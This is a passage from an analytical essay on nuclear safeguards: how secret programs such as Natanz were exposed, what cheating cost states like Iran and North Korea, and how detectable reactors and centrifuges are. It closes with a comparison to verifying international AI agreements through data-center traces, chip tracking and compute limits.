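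Former Israeli officials told the American news organization ProPublica that the Mossad discovered the plant in 2000 and tipped off an Iranian dissident group, which made it public two years later. ElBaradei also said he had heard that the information came from the Mossad. This was widely believed by the time The Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran* appeared.

The evidence that governments knew first is strong, since Hibbs reported it within months and the head of the IAEA backed him on the dates. The claim that one of them briefed the NCRI is less certain. It rests largely on unnamed officers who have an interest in taking the credit, and their account differs from Lewis's, which described a leak at about the time of the American briefing in Vienna. The mistake about Natanz could have come from a garbled briefing or from an informant who knew the building contractors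 but not the machines. An intelligence source is the more likely explanation, because the NCRI named the same two sites within weeks of the Vienna briefing.

Whoever was behind it, the press conference mattered because until then the agency had been studying the coordinates in private. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran Building Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities* describes how the institute used the NCRI's information to find both sites on satellite images, which it released that December. Iran canceled a visit by ElBaradei the same month, but he visited Natanz in February 2003.

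The group's later claims were less reliable. In November 2004 it said that Iran aimed to have a bomb by the middle of 2005, two years earlier than Israel estimated, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2004). After the group made another claim in 2010, a State Department spokesman called its record "some accurate, some not", according to The Nation's *What the ‘Wall Street Journal’ and the MEK Get Very Wrong*. The exile group's claims are worth checking, but they prove little alone because it wants to bring down the government it accuses.

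### Why governments share secrets or keep them

The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019) that governments often want to reveal a violation but fear exposing how they learned of it. Natanz seems to fit this pattern. American officials would not say how they knew about the plant, and Lewis thought this was partly because the CIA had recruited Urs Tinner inside the Khan network. The network was still supplying Libya, so a careless disclosure about Iran could have deprived the CIA of intelligence on both countries.

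An international agency can ease the problem if it can check a tip and act on it without disclosing it. Using new data, Carnegie and Carson found that governments shared more intelligence with the IAEA after it improved its protection of secrets. The agency also strengthened its inspections over the same decades, so it is hard to say how much the improved secrecy helped to catch or deter violators.

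Governments also stay silent for reasons other than protecting sources. In another article, *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson argue that publicity can weaken a treaty, because it shows other members how much cheating goes on and makes the cheat look more threatening to its rivals. In 2014 slides for that study, they predict that a government enforcing the rules will conceal a violation only if exposure would not make the violator stop and would probably lead others to violate too. Israel stayed silent after it bombed the Syrian reactor because it feared that humiliating Assad would provoke him to retaliate.

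Some governments distrust the IAEA's use of outside intelligence. LobeLog's *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices* quotes a call for the Board to regulate how the agency handles intelligence, because others could misuse it to undermine the agency's independence. Russia's governor on the Board raised similar worries in 2014. In *Intel Inside*, Hibbs (2012) described how outside information became central to the agency's work after Iraq and warned that poor vetting would damage its credibility. The forged Niger documents show that the agency does receive false information.

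Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, accepts that sharing intelligence with the IAEA carries risks for both sides but considers it critical to verification. Inspectors can legally enter a building and wipe its surfaces for samples, but they need to know which building to inspect. Spies can help because they can look anywhere, though other governments have little reason to believe their findings until someone neutral has checked them. At Yongbyon, the IAEA's own samples gave it grounds to take the American photographs seriously, and it used the photographs to decide where to request access.

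Intelligence estimates also tended to be better for countries under stricter IAEA inspection. Alex Bollfrass, a nuclear security researcher, reported this in Good Authority, a political science publication, after comparing Cold War estimates by American, British, West German and East German services. He suggested that inspectors make secret work harder to hide even if they only check the accounts of declared plants.

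### How often intelligence was wrong

Bollfrass calculates that American and British estimates were right well over 90% of the time, while continental European services were wrong about half the time. Since the 1960s, underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates.

In *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, Miller (2022) examined nearly 200 American assessments of foreign governments' nuclear intentions from 1957 to 1966. Close to 80% of those he could test were correct. The assessments went from highly inaccurate in the late 1950s to highly accurate in the 1960s, which he attributes to analysts learning from their early failures. An earlier conference paper, *Misunderestimation* (2006), describes the American record as uneven, with overestimates of some programs and underestimates of others. The findings differ partly because the studies assess different things, and it is easier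 to judge whether a country wants a bomb than to estimate how many years it needs to build one.

Bollfrass found that analysts did worse on programs that relied heavily on imports, which surprised him because supply chains ought to be easier to track. American agencies, for example, knew most of what Libya had bought and still estimated that it could have a bomb as early as 2007. Bollfrass also found that analysts misjudged programs more often if the country produced nuclear energy. Miller, however, concludes that an energy program makes a parallel weapons program more likely to be detected. Both findings can be true, because a civilian program attracts attention and also provides innocent explanations for what people see.

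Intelligence agencies underestimated Iraq's nuclear program before 1991 and overestimated it in 2002. Bollfrass treats the 2002 error as a major exception, but it had far worse consequences because it helped start a war. Iran's record is still in dispute. *Politics vs. Protocol* (2019), published by FDD, a Washington think tank that favors a hard line on Iran, argues that the archive stolen from Tehran contradicts the 2007 American judgment that Iran had halted its weapons program in 2003. The IAEA takes a middle position, that the coordinated effort ended by the end of 2003 but some related work continued until 2009.

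In 2013, anonymous sources said Syria had about 50 tonnes of hidden uranium, close to the 55 tonnes of fuel rods that inspectors counted in 2026.

### The programs nobody found

All these figures leave out any program that is still secret. Until a hidden program is found, a service that missed it looks the same as one that correctly reported no program, so studies of accuracy probably overstate how often analysts were right. The slides for Carnegie and Carson's study of publicity list 13 cases, and a case qualified only if American intelligence had concluded that a program existed.

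The same caution applies to Baker, who reports that the strongest version of IAEA inspection, with the Additional Protocol, has had no known major failure, and that the programs earlier inspections missed all came to light or ended before they produced a weapon. Failures that remain undiscovered would not be counted. Iran was applying the protocol from January 2016, and until 2018 it kept undeclared material or heavily contaminated equipment at Turquzabad. The agency learned of the site because of the Israeli raid on the archive, and according to Ilnai (2025), in *How Mossad stole Iran's nuclear playbook*, Israeli intelligence had not known of it either. The site stored leftovers, so missing it was hardly a major failure, but inspectors missed it even though they had short-notice access.

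If every hidden program ran the same risk of exposure each year, a median delay of twelve years would imply an annual risk of about 5.6%, and roughly 18% of programs would still be secret after thirty years. The real risk varies a great deal. It is higher while a state is building and buying, and probably falls once the work stops, so small experiments that ended long ago are the most likely to have escaped detection.

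The best check available is to look at what turned up when a regime fell and outsiders could search.

- Romania's new government reported plutonium that no foreign government is known to have detected, though Washington had worried that Romania might divert reactor fuel.
- The Iraq Survey Group had the run of the country after the 2003 invasion. It learned of centrifuge papers and parts that inspectors had missed, but found no program.
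- In Syria, the IAEA learned that one of the suspected sites had been meant for reprocessing, and found a large stock of fuel. Israel had known of the store, but not, it seems, that most of the uranium was finished fuel.

In each country the search turned up something inspectors had missed. None revealed an unsuspected industrial-scale program, which is mildly reassuring. But Iraq and Syria had been under suspicion for years, so only Romania's case shows how well outsiders detect covert work in a country they are not watching closely. New rulers may not know everything either. Syria's new government, for example, said it had not known about the uranium store.

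Even with a cooperative government's records, inspectors could account for South Africa's highly enriched uranium only to within roughly one bomb's worth. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk announced that the country had built and dismantled six bombs. The government gave the IAEA the history of the program, the names of those involved and the daily records of its enrichment plant. According to the National Academies committee, inspectors could then match production to the declared stock of highly enriched uranium to within 25 kilograms, or about 5%.

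## Whether cheating paid

North Korea is the only state that cheated after joining the NPT and ended up with nuclear weapons. South Africa also built bombs, but it did so before it joined, so it broke no safeguards agreement in making them.

| State | What it obtained | What it paid |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 600 g of low-enriched uranium | More than $3 billion for the program, years of extra sanctions, and suspicions that helped justify the 2003 invasion |
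| North Korea | About 60 warheads, plus fuel oil and food aid | UN sanctions since 2006 and the loss of most legal exports |
| Libya | An end to most American sanctions | Perhaps $200 million to $700 million for help and equipment it hardly used |
| Syria | Nothing it could use | The reactor |
| Iran | The 2015 deal, and enough 60% uranium for about ten bombs after further enrichment | Sanctions, sabotage and two wars |
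| Romania, South Korea, Egypt | Laboratory practice | Almost nothing |

Some of these states would have faced sanctions even if they had not cheated. The Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq in August 1990 for invading Kuwait, when the nuclear program was still secret. After the war, however, it made lifting the oil embargo conditional on disarmament, and Iraq could not legally sell oil again until December 1996. An honest declaration in April 1991 might have allowed sales to resume sooner.

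Libya gained more by giving up its nuclear program than it would have by continuing it. The United States lifted its trade embargo in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. But the sanctions were partly a response to Libya's weapons programs, so some of what Qaddafi gained was relief from penalties he had brought on himself.

### Iran's losses and its leverage

The Stimson Center's *Gaza War Puts New Strain on Iran’s Economy* reports that Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.2 million barrels a day in 2017 to under 0.4 million in 2020 after the United States restored its sanctions. At $70 a barrel, the difference is worth about $46 billion a year. The economy grew by 8.8% in 2016 and shrank by 2.3% in 2018.

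Estimates of the total loss are much larger. The Middle East Forum's *Will Iranians Finally Get Rid of the Nuclear Burden?* puts the loss in oil and goods trade since 2012 at $1.5 trillion, about four times Iran's yearly output. The German broadcaster DW cites estimates of two to three trillion. Even if Iran had lost 1.8 million barrels a day throughout those thirteen years, the oil would have been worth only about $600 billion. The rest of the estimated loss depends on how much trade Iran would have had without sanctions. The Middle East Forum, an American group hostile to Iran's government, compares non-oil exports with Iran's own target of $120 billion a year, which Iran might have missed even without sanctions.

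The 2026 war was expensive too. FDD's *Total Iran Economic Damage Estimate* (2026) estimates the damage at $50 billion to $299 billion, most likely $144 billion, or 40% of prewar output. AIJAC (2026), an Australian pro-Israel group, breaks the $144 billion down into $53 billion of lost oil, gas and petrochemical income and $91 billion to replace military hardware and infrastructure. It adds that the Iranian government's figure was $270 billion. In August, Knox (2026) reported a slightly higher figure in *Iranian experts estimate economic losses from Operation Epic Fury at $280 billion*. Iran had a motive to give a high figure because it was seeking money for reconstruction. These sums exclude deaths. The twelve days of bombing in June 2025 alone killed 1,060 people, about 40% of them civilians, according to Phenomenal World's *Economic Resilience* (2025).

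Cheating caused only some of these losses. The United States had other disputes with Iran, over issues such as terrorism and missiles, and had banned nearly all trade with it in 1995, before learning of Natanz. Most of the nuclear penalties came after 2002, for enrichment that Iran carried on openly against the Security Council's orders. South Korea, which had ended its undeclared experiments years before admitting to them in 2004, faced almost no penalty. Iran would probably have been treated leniently if it had permanently given up enrichment in 2003.

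In return, Iran gained a bargaining position. The Council had ordered it to stop enriching, but the 2015 deal let it continue on a small scale and lifted many sanctions. The June 2026 memorandum promised more. TRT World's *Does an economic jackpot await Iran after sanctions removal?* (2026) lists an end to decades of sanctions, the release of tens of billions of dollars in frozen assets and a $300 billion reconstruction fund. But the United States left the 2015 deal after three years, and fighting resumed within weeks of the 2026 memorandum. Even if Washington had kept its word, the fund would have covered only the war damage. Iran's leverage mostly brought relief from penalties that its nuclear program had caused.

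Iran still has some of that leverage because other governments want to know where its 60% enriched uranium is. The United States has offered up to $20 million for information on the nuclear program (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*).

Iran would have lost little electricity by forgoing enrichment, since its only working power reactor, at Bushehr, runs on Russian fuel. It is harder to say how much richer the country would have been. *Economic Implications for Europe of a Potential Reintegration of Iran* calculates that ending sanctions could more than triple Iran's output if its productivity also caught up with Turkey's or South Korea's. Lifting sanctions would not guarantee those productivity gains, so the figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

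### What North Korea's bombs cost

North Korea received aid in return for restraint and faced sanctions for defiance. The Congressional Research Service counted more than $1.3 billion in American aid between 1995 and 2008, a little over half of it food. The Security Council's sanctions did little economic harm until 2016 and 2017, when the Council banned North Korean exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles. South Korea's trade agency estimated that the North's exports then fell by 86% in 2018, to about $240 million. South Korea's central bank estimated that the North's economy shrank by 3.5% in 2017 and 4.1% in 2018.

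Average income in the North is about one-thirtieth of that in the South, but sanctions explain only a small part of the gap, which was already huge before the first nuclear test. Without bombs, North Korea would probably still have been poor, but it might also have been safe. The United States held back from attacking in 1994 largely because war would have devastated Seoul, which is within range of the North's artillery. The North's rulers evidently did not want to rely on that, and by their own standards the weapons were probably worth the economic harm.

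### Hiders, sprinters and sheltered states

The political scientist Vipin Narang has done the main research on how states pursue the bomb. *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (Narang, 2017) argued that a state's method affects its chances of success, and he developed the idea in his 2022 book, *Seeking the Bomb*. By his count, at least 29 countries made some effort toward nuclear weapons, 19 tried to build them and 10 succeeded (Dizikes, 2022, *A look at how countries go nuclear, and why some do not*).

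Narang divides the states that sought the bomb into three groups. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and India were "sprinters", too strong for anyone to stop. Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were "sheltered" by a great power that found them useful. The rest were "hiders". *Seeking The Bomb* (Switzer, 2024), a review of Narang's book, counts ten hiders, of which only South Africa got the bomb. All nine states in the other two groups got it.

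The perfect scores result partly from how the categories are defined, since a state that a great power had stopped would hardly count as sheltered. The result for hiders is more informative, and it suggests that North Korea's success owed little to secrecy. Inspectors caught North Korea within months, but it continued its program for fourteen years until its first test. Narang thinks it could not have done so without China's protection.

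The states that stopped short of trying are "hedgers", which keep the option open. Narang predicts a state's strategy from a series of questions: whether it faces a serious threat, whether a great power has promised to defend it, whether its politicians agree on wanting a bomb, and whether others could stop it. He predicts that a threatened state with a united leadership, powerful enemies and no protector will hide its program. Dizikes reports that the model fits more than 85% of past cases. Switzer thinks the first question is circular, since states usually decide to build a bomb because of a threat, and he regards the model as a rule of thumb that nobody can test statistically.

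A one-in-ten chance of success may still tempt a leader if failure has mild consequences. Narang says hiders often expect to lose the program but keep power, and Assad kept power for seventeen years after Israel bombed his reactor. Military action removed the rulers of Iraq and Libya, whom Narang contrasts with Assad, but Saddam Hussein had ended his program twelve years before he fell, and Qaddafi more than seven. No ruler in these cases lost power while still secretly building a bomb.

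That understates how much failure hurt Saddam, whose record of concealment made the false accusations of 2002 believable. If he had never had a secret program, the invasion would have been much harder to justify.

### Whether bombing delays a program

Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which attackers targeted nuclear sites or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Kreps's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* covers attacks that governments carried out or seriously considered up to 2000. It found that fear of retaliation and the prospect of condemnation did little to deter attackers. Governments were more likely to strike when they believed the target might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. A cheater's risk of being attacked therefore depends heavily on who its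 enemies are, which helps explain why Syria's reactor was bombed while South Korea received a statement of concern.

Kreps and Fuhrmann's *Attacking the Atom* concluded that strikes were more effective than skeptics claimed, but less effective than supporters claimed. The outcome seems to depend largely on the target's skills. The Belfer Center brief on Osirak distinguishes an attack on a single research reactor from one on a state that is mastering the whole fuel cycle. Syria had depended on North Korea for its reactor design and, as far as anyone knows, never started another reactor after the strike. Iraq had its own scientists and plenty of money, and it switched to enrichment after Osirak was bombed.

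Iran makes its own centrifuges, so it should be able to rebuild. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reports in *Was It Worth It?* that Iran does not seem to have enriched any uranium since June 2025, though it still has about eleven tons of enriched material. The strikes have stopped production for some seventeen months, if outsiders are right, but inspectors have lost track of the most dangerous part of the stock. The 2015 deal kept Iran within its limits for about three and a half years, with inspectors on site throughout. It also cost its supporters far less. According to the same article, the war did $58 billion of damage in the Gulf states, and the United States used more than half of its prewar stock of Patriot missiles. Governments that have borne such losses may hesitate to risk them again, and that would lower the risk for the next cheater.

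### An uneven Security Council

The Board of Governors has reported six states to the Security Council, which has imposed new sanctions on only two of them, Iran and North Korea. It sanctioned Iran in December 2006, ten months after the Board's report. Sanctions on North Korea took thirteen years. The Council invited the country to comply in 1993, did nothing when the Board reported it again in February 2003, and imposed sanctions only after the nuclear test of October 2006. Iraq was already under an embargo when the Board reported it in 1991. The Council did not penalize Syria, and the Board had reported Romania and Libya only for information.

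The Security Council kept adding sanctions on North Korea until December 2017, with Chinese and Russian votes. In May 2022 China and Russia vetoed further measures, and in March 2024 a Russian veto shut down the panel of experts that monitored the existing ones. A state considering cheating could reasonably conclude that the Council would respond late, and perhaps not at all if the state had a friendly permanent member.

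Enforcement came mostly from the United States and Israel, which aimed it at their enemies. American sanctions cut Iran's oil exports after 2018, and the UN Security Council had no part in the decisions to bomb Syria and Iran.

### The lesson of Qaddafi's fall

Western aircraft began bombing Qaddafi's forces in March 2011, a little over seven years after he had agreed to disarm. Within days, North Korea's foreign ministry called the deal a trick to disarm Libya before attacking it. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Qaddafi for loading his nuclear equipment onto a ship and handing it to the West. When John Bolton, then the US national security adviser, proposed Libya as the model for disarming North Korea in 2018, the North threatened to cancel its leader's first meeting with Donald Trump.

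Keeping the program probably would not have saved Qaddafi. Inspectors had found that Libya was far from able to build a bomb. The 2011 war began with an uprising, which a nuclear program could not have prevented, though a finished bomb might have kept foreign aircraft away.

Libya's fate cannot explain why other states sought weapons. North Korea had tested twice before Qaddafi's death, and Iran accepted the strictest inspections in the world four years after it. Libya's example probably matters more to a state that already has bombs and is deciding whether to give them up.

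Iran's experience may be more persuasive. It kept to the 2015 deal and lost the benefits when Washington withdrew. Both wars then began while it was still dealing with the inspectors or with Washington. Nobody has bombed North Korea, which expelled its inspectors and built an arsenal. Iran's government could fairly conclude that stopping just short of a bomb was the most dangerous position. Its critics answer that Iran would have given nobody a reason to attack if it had built no enrichment plants. Both may be right, but the critics' advice comes too late for a state that already has the material for a bomb.

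### The states that never tried

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy worried that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Today there are nine, and inspections are not the only reason the number is so low. Sweden and Switzerland explored building a bomb until the late 1960s and, in Narang's account, gave up because their politicians could not agree on it. West Germany and Japan relied on American protection. Shaw (2022), in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, objects that Narang studied only countries that had considered the bomb, so his theory cannot explain the majority that never did.

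*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* describes one way the system probably does deter cheating. A civilian nuclear industry draws more attention to secret work and makes the country more vulnerable to sanctions. A country whose power stations run on imported fuel could lose part of its electricity supply if it cheated. South Korea was planning such an industry in the mid-1970s when American pressure, including threats to its nuclear imports, led it to drop a secret weapons program.

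The threat of sanctions leaves few records when it works, because the state gives up early or never starts. The well-known cheaters are the ones it failed to stop, so their histories make sanctions look weaker than they are. Most of them also had less to lose from sanctions. North Korea had been under American sanctions since 1950, and Iran, Libya and Syria were all on bad terms with Washington by the time they were secretly buying equipment.

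## Visible traces of nuclear and AI programs

Outsiders' chances of finding a secret program depend partly on the heat it gives off and the buildings, purchases and staff it needs. Satellites can pick out a working reactor, but a centrifuge plant is almost invisible to them. An AI data center can be as visible as a reactor or as hard to spot as a centrifuge plant, depending on its size.

### Reactors and reprocessing plants

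The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2007* explains that satellites can detect a reactor's waste heat, which gives considerable protection against secret plutonium production in countries whose used fuel is under inspection. But a reactor gives off this heat only once it is running, so the method could not have detected Syria's reactor, which never started.

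A reprocessing plant is harder to identify. Satellite images may show its thick shielding walls during construction, but the finished plant looks like other industrial buildings. Its best trace is krypton-85, a radioactive gas that builds up in reactor fuel and escapes when workers cut the fuel open and dissolve it. *Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing* (Schoeppner, 2018) examines how well air samples could reveal these releases. The gas is hard to capture and has a half-life of 10.8 years, so it lasts long enough to detect. For the same reasons, decades of reprocessing in a handful of countries have left so much krypton-85 in the air that a small new release soon becomes indistinguishable from the background.

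Schoeppner calculated that two or three stations downwind of North Korea's plant at Yongbyon, or of Israel's at Dimona, could confirm a shutdown. Finding a plant at an unknown location is much harder. To search 10 million square kilometers, roughly the area of the United States or China, with 90% certainty, a monitoring agency would need about 50 air samples a day from random places. Even then, a small plant that separated one or two bombs' worth of plutonium a year would go undetected about half the time. Tripling the samples would reduce the chance of missing it to about one in eight (½ × ½ × ½). If every country stopped reprocessing, including for civilian purposes, the background would fall to about 15% of its present level in thirty years, and the search would become much easier.

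Nobody samples wide areas for signs of secret nuclear work, although the Additional Protocol allows it if the IAEA's Board approves. A 1999 study for the agency found such sampling too expensive, according to the National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021). The samples might also reveal activities that neighboring countries would rather keep private.

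### Why centrifuges are hard to find

Enrichment was once the most conspicuous step in making a bomb. The main early method, gaseous diffusion, used hundreds or thousands of large compressors to push uranium gas through porous barriers. Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, quotes MIT nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp's description of the American plant at Oak Ridge, which employed 12,000 people at its wartime peak, covered 44 acres under one roof and in 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, Kemp wrote, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

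Kemp, Houston Wood and Alexander Glaser explained in Physics Today (2008) why a centrifuge plant is hard to detect. It uses about 160 watts per square meter, about as much as a food services building, whereas a diffusion plant uses 10,000. Infrared cameras therefore cannot distinguish it from its neighbors. Most of its pipes operate below atmospheric pressure, so very little uranium gas leaks out, and instruments cannot detect the leaks more than a few kilometers away. Air samples can help confirm a suspicion about a particular building, but they are impractical for searching a country.

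The conversion plants that make the gas may be easier to find, because they work at high pressure and leak more. Kemp (2008), in *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols*, proposed looking for them. The International Panel on Fissile Materials estimated that a modern conversion plant would release about 20 grams of the six tonnes of uranium needed for a bomb, or roughly three parts in a million. The leaked gas forms a compound of uranium and fluorine, which would distinguish it from the natural uranium in ordinary dust. But in 2007 nobody had developed a detector for this purpose, so the panel could not say from how far away the leaks could be detected. *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (2016), a review by Kemp, found that no country or agency had deployed a robust system for detecting secret nuclear work from its traces in the environment. He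 expected that long-term verification would have to rely on other methods.

Detecting a facility does not always reveal its purpose. Arms Control Wonk (2014) describes an underground site at Hagap in North Korea that American intelligence had known about since 1996. Analysts variously suspected that it was a reprocessing plant, an explosives test site or a reactor. One specialist later thought it was an archive for the ruling party.

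### Procurement trails

Purchases have often revealed nuclear activity that satellites could not. Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that this evidence may disappear, because nearly any state could build a basic 1960s-design centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled parts. He cites declassified American and British government studies. MIT News' *3 Questions* reports that he studied 21 centrifuge programs and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. More than a dozen countries, including Italy and Sweden, had developed centrifuges independently. In his view, the remaining barrier was the difficulty of managing a research program, which seems to have held back Libya and possibly Iraq.

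The states that caused the most concern, including Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea, could not make centrifuges on their own and relied on illicit or questionable purchases abroad, according to the presentation *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*. Such purchases exposed Libya's program and helped American analysts identify the plant at Natanz. Kemp may still be right about what is possible, since Italy and Sweden had stronger industries than most of the states that cheated. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, admired Kemp's article but doubted that it would settle a question that had divided American specialists since 1945.

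3D printing may weaken the trail further. Allison and Herzog warn that it could let a state make centrifuge rotors without buying them. Intelligence agencies now use software to search trade, shipping and financial records for suspicious patterns. But Allison and Herzog expect the technology that helps cheaters to improve steadily because commercial demand pays for it, whereas detection has tended to improve in bursts after a crisis, as it did after Iraq.

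### What a data center gives away

AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a large data center needs both a big power supply and a lot of cooling. Analysts often measure its computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square meters. That is 5,000 watts per square meter, half the power density of a gaseous diffusion plant and about thirty times that of a centrifuge plant.

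A site of this size needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a small building. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. Towers are worth building only above about 5 to 10 megawatts, so smaller data centers use the same kinds of cooling equipment as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets.

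The table compares the main types of site. It assumes that Kemp's cafeteria-sized centrifuge plant covers 600 square meters.

| Site | Power or heat | Main outward trace |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, 1945 | Nearly three times Detroit's electricity use | Size, power supply |
| Reactor like Syria's | 25 MW of heat | River cooling, heat once it runs |
| Reprocessing plant | Not distinctive | Krypton-85 |
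| Centrifuge plant, one bomb a year | About 0.1 MW | Almost none at a distance |
| Data center, 10,000 H100-equivalents | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers |
| Data center, 1,000 H100-equivalents | About 1 MW | Chillers like a hospital's |
| Data center, 100 H100-equivalents | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning |

A reactor like Syria's would have given off as much heat as a data center with 25,000 H100-equivalents. A centrifuge plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year would use about as much power as 100 AI chips.

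Koopmanschap and Barten base their detection limit on a test by the AI researcher Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognize data centers in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below that level (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). Four sites are very little evidence, since a program that could find half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. The sample also had no site between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on a single open analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. However, the cooling equipment is a separate reason to expect detection to become harder below about 10 megawatts.

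Analysts also have to establish what a site is for. An unreported reactor is suspicious, but most large data centers are ordinary businesses. A 2023 estimate, probably too low, put the number of data centers above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide. Electricity records can help, because a data center uses power at a nearly constant rate day and night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too, and the United States alone had 137 identified cryptocurrency sites with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. Investigators would also need the utility to share its records.

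Network traffic is a limited sign of AI training because the chips exchange enormous amounts of data inside the building, while traffic to and from the outside is modest and irregular. Sensors that pick up the noise or vibration of cooling equipment work only near a suspected site, much like air sampling around a centrifuge plant.

All these estimates assume that the operator is not trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could not rule out that a state was deliberately hiding a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

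### Counting chips

Investigators can also try to find out where the chips went. Epoch AI, a research group whose data Koopmanschap and Barten use, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China. The other 3.4 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers, and Epoch AI could not assign them to particular owners.

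Inspectors can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI had matched only 15% of the chips, or about 3 million, to specific data centers, though it had looked only for large sites and used public sources. Governments could demand sales records and inspect warehouses, so they should be able to locate many more.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remainder and leave about a million chips, or 5% of the total, unaccounted for. The uncertainty in South Africa's highly enriched uranium was about the same share, and it came to one bomb's worth. A million chips could fill a hundred sites with 10,000 chips each. The estimate sets an upper limit on how many chips a violator could have, but that limit is far above the size of site an agreement might need to find.

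### Two kinds of choke point

Fissile material is the choke point for nuclear weapons, but the equipment for making it is not limited to a few suppliers. Many countries have uranium, and Kemp thinks most could build centrifuges.

The supply of advanced chips is much more concentrated. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. An inspection agency could therefore follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data center, and in the worst case governments could stop production at a few known plants. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible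 at present.

On this point an AI agreement would have a clear advantage over the NPT, but only if the countries that host these companies took part and China, which has its own chipmakers, did too. Tracking new chips would also miss the millions that companies bought before the agreement took effect. Inspectors would have to find those separately, much as the IAEA had to establish how much plutonium North Korea had made before 1992.

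Old chips would become less of a concern faster than old plutonium would. Chips break down and newer models outperform them, while plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years. If an agreement stopped companies from making better chips, though, the old ones would stay useful for longer.

### Machines that leave no residue

Like centrifuges, AI chips can switch quickly from permitted to forbidden work. A centrifuge contains only a few grams of gas, so operators can empty it in less than an hour. According to an estimate in the Physics Today article, a plant making reactor fuel could start producing weapons uranium within days. A data center can switch from answering customers' questions to training a new model as soon as its operator loads a different program.

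A centrifuge that has made highly enriched uranium may leave particles that inspectors can find years later, but a chip keeps no comparable record of its past calculations unless someone logged them.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent ways to fill this gap for large projects, defined as thousands of chips running for several months. Three rely on equipment: security features built into the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors that measure things like power use, so that inspectors can check whether the declared work explains the readings. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Whistleblower programs and interviews need relatively little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. The equipment could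 give stronger evidence, but a violator could probably get around it until researchers solve several technical problems. The paper treats satellite images only as a supplement.

The kind of bookkeeping that the IAEA uses also does not work for software. Plutonium taken from a store leaves a shortfall in the accounts, but copying a trained AI model leaves the original in place. The copy can run on any suitable chips, and a recipient may not need to repeat the training that would have made the project visible.

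### Falling computing needs

A bomb physically requires a minimum amount of fissile material, but AI has no known equivalent. As researchers improve training methods, training a model with given abilities takes fewer calculations, so developers can gradually reach the abilities a fixed computing limit was meant to prevent without exceeding it.

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would ban training runs above a set number of operations. The limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. If it achieves 40% of that in practice, the time for a training run is

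time = operations / (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ per second)

At this rate 100,000 chips would need about nine and a half months to reach 10²⁷ operations, and 100 chips would reach 10²⁴ in the same time. The calculation ignores practical problems such as fitting a large model into the memory of a small group of chips. Breaking a 10²⁷ limit would take a site that draws about 100 megawatts, while breaking a 10²⁴ limit might take no more power than a cafeteria-sized centrifuge plant. If smaller training runs could produce dangerous abilities, governments would have to lower the limit, and each reduction would allow violations at smaller sites that are harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden sites to fail before chip tracking or the monitoring of known data centers does.

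### Checking a ban on research

An agreement could try to slow this decline by banning the research that causes it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check compliance. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization that favors halting the development of AI smarter than humans.

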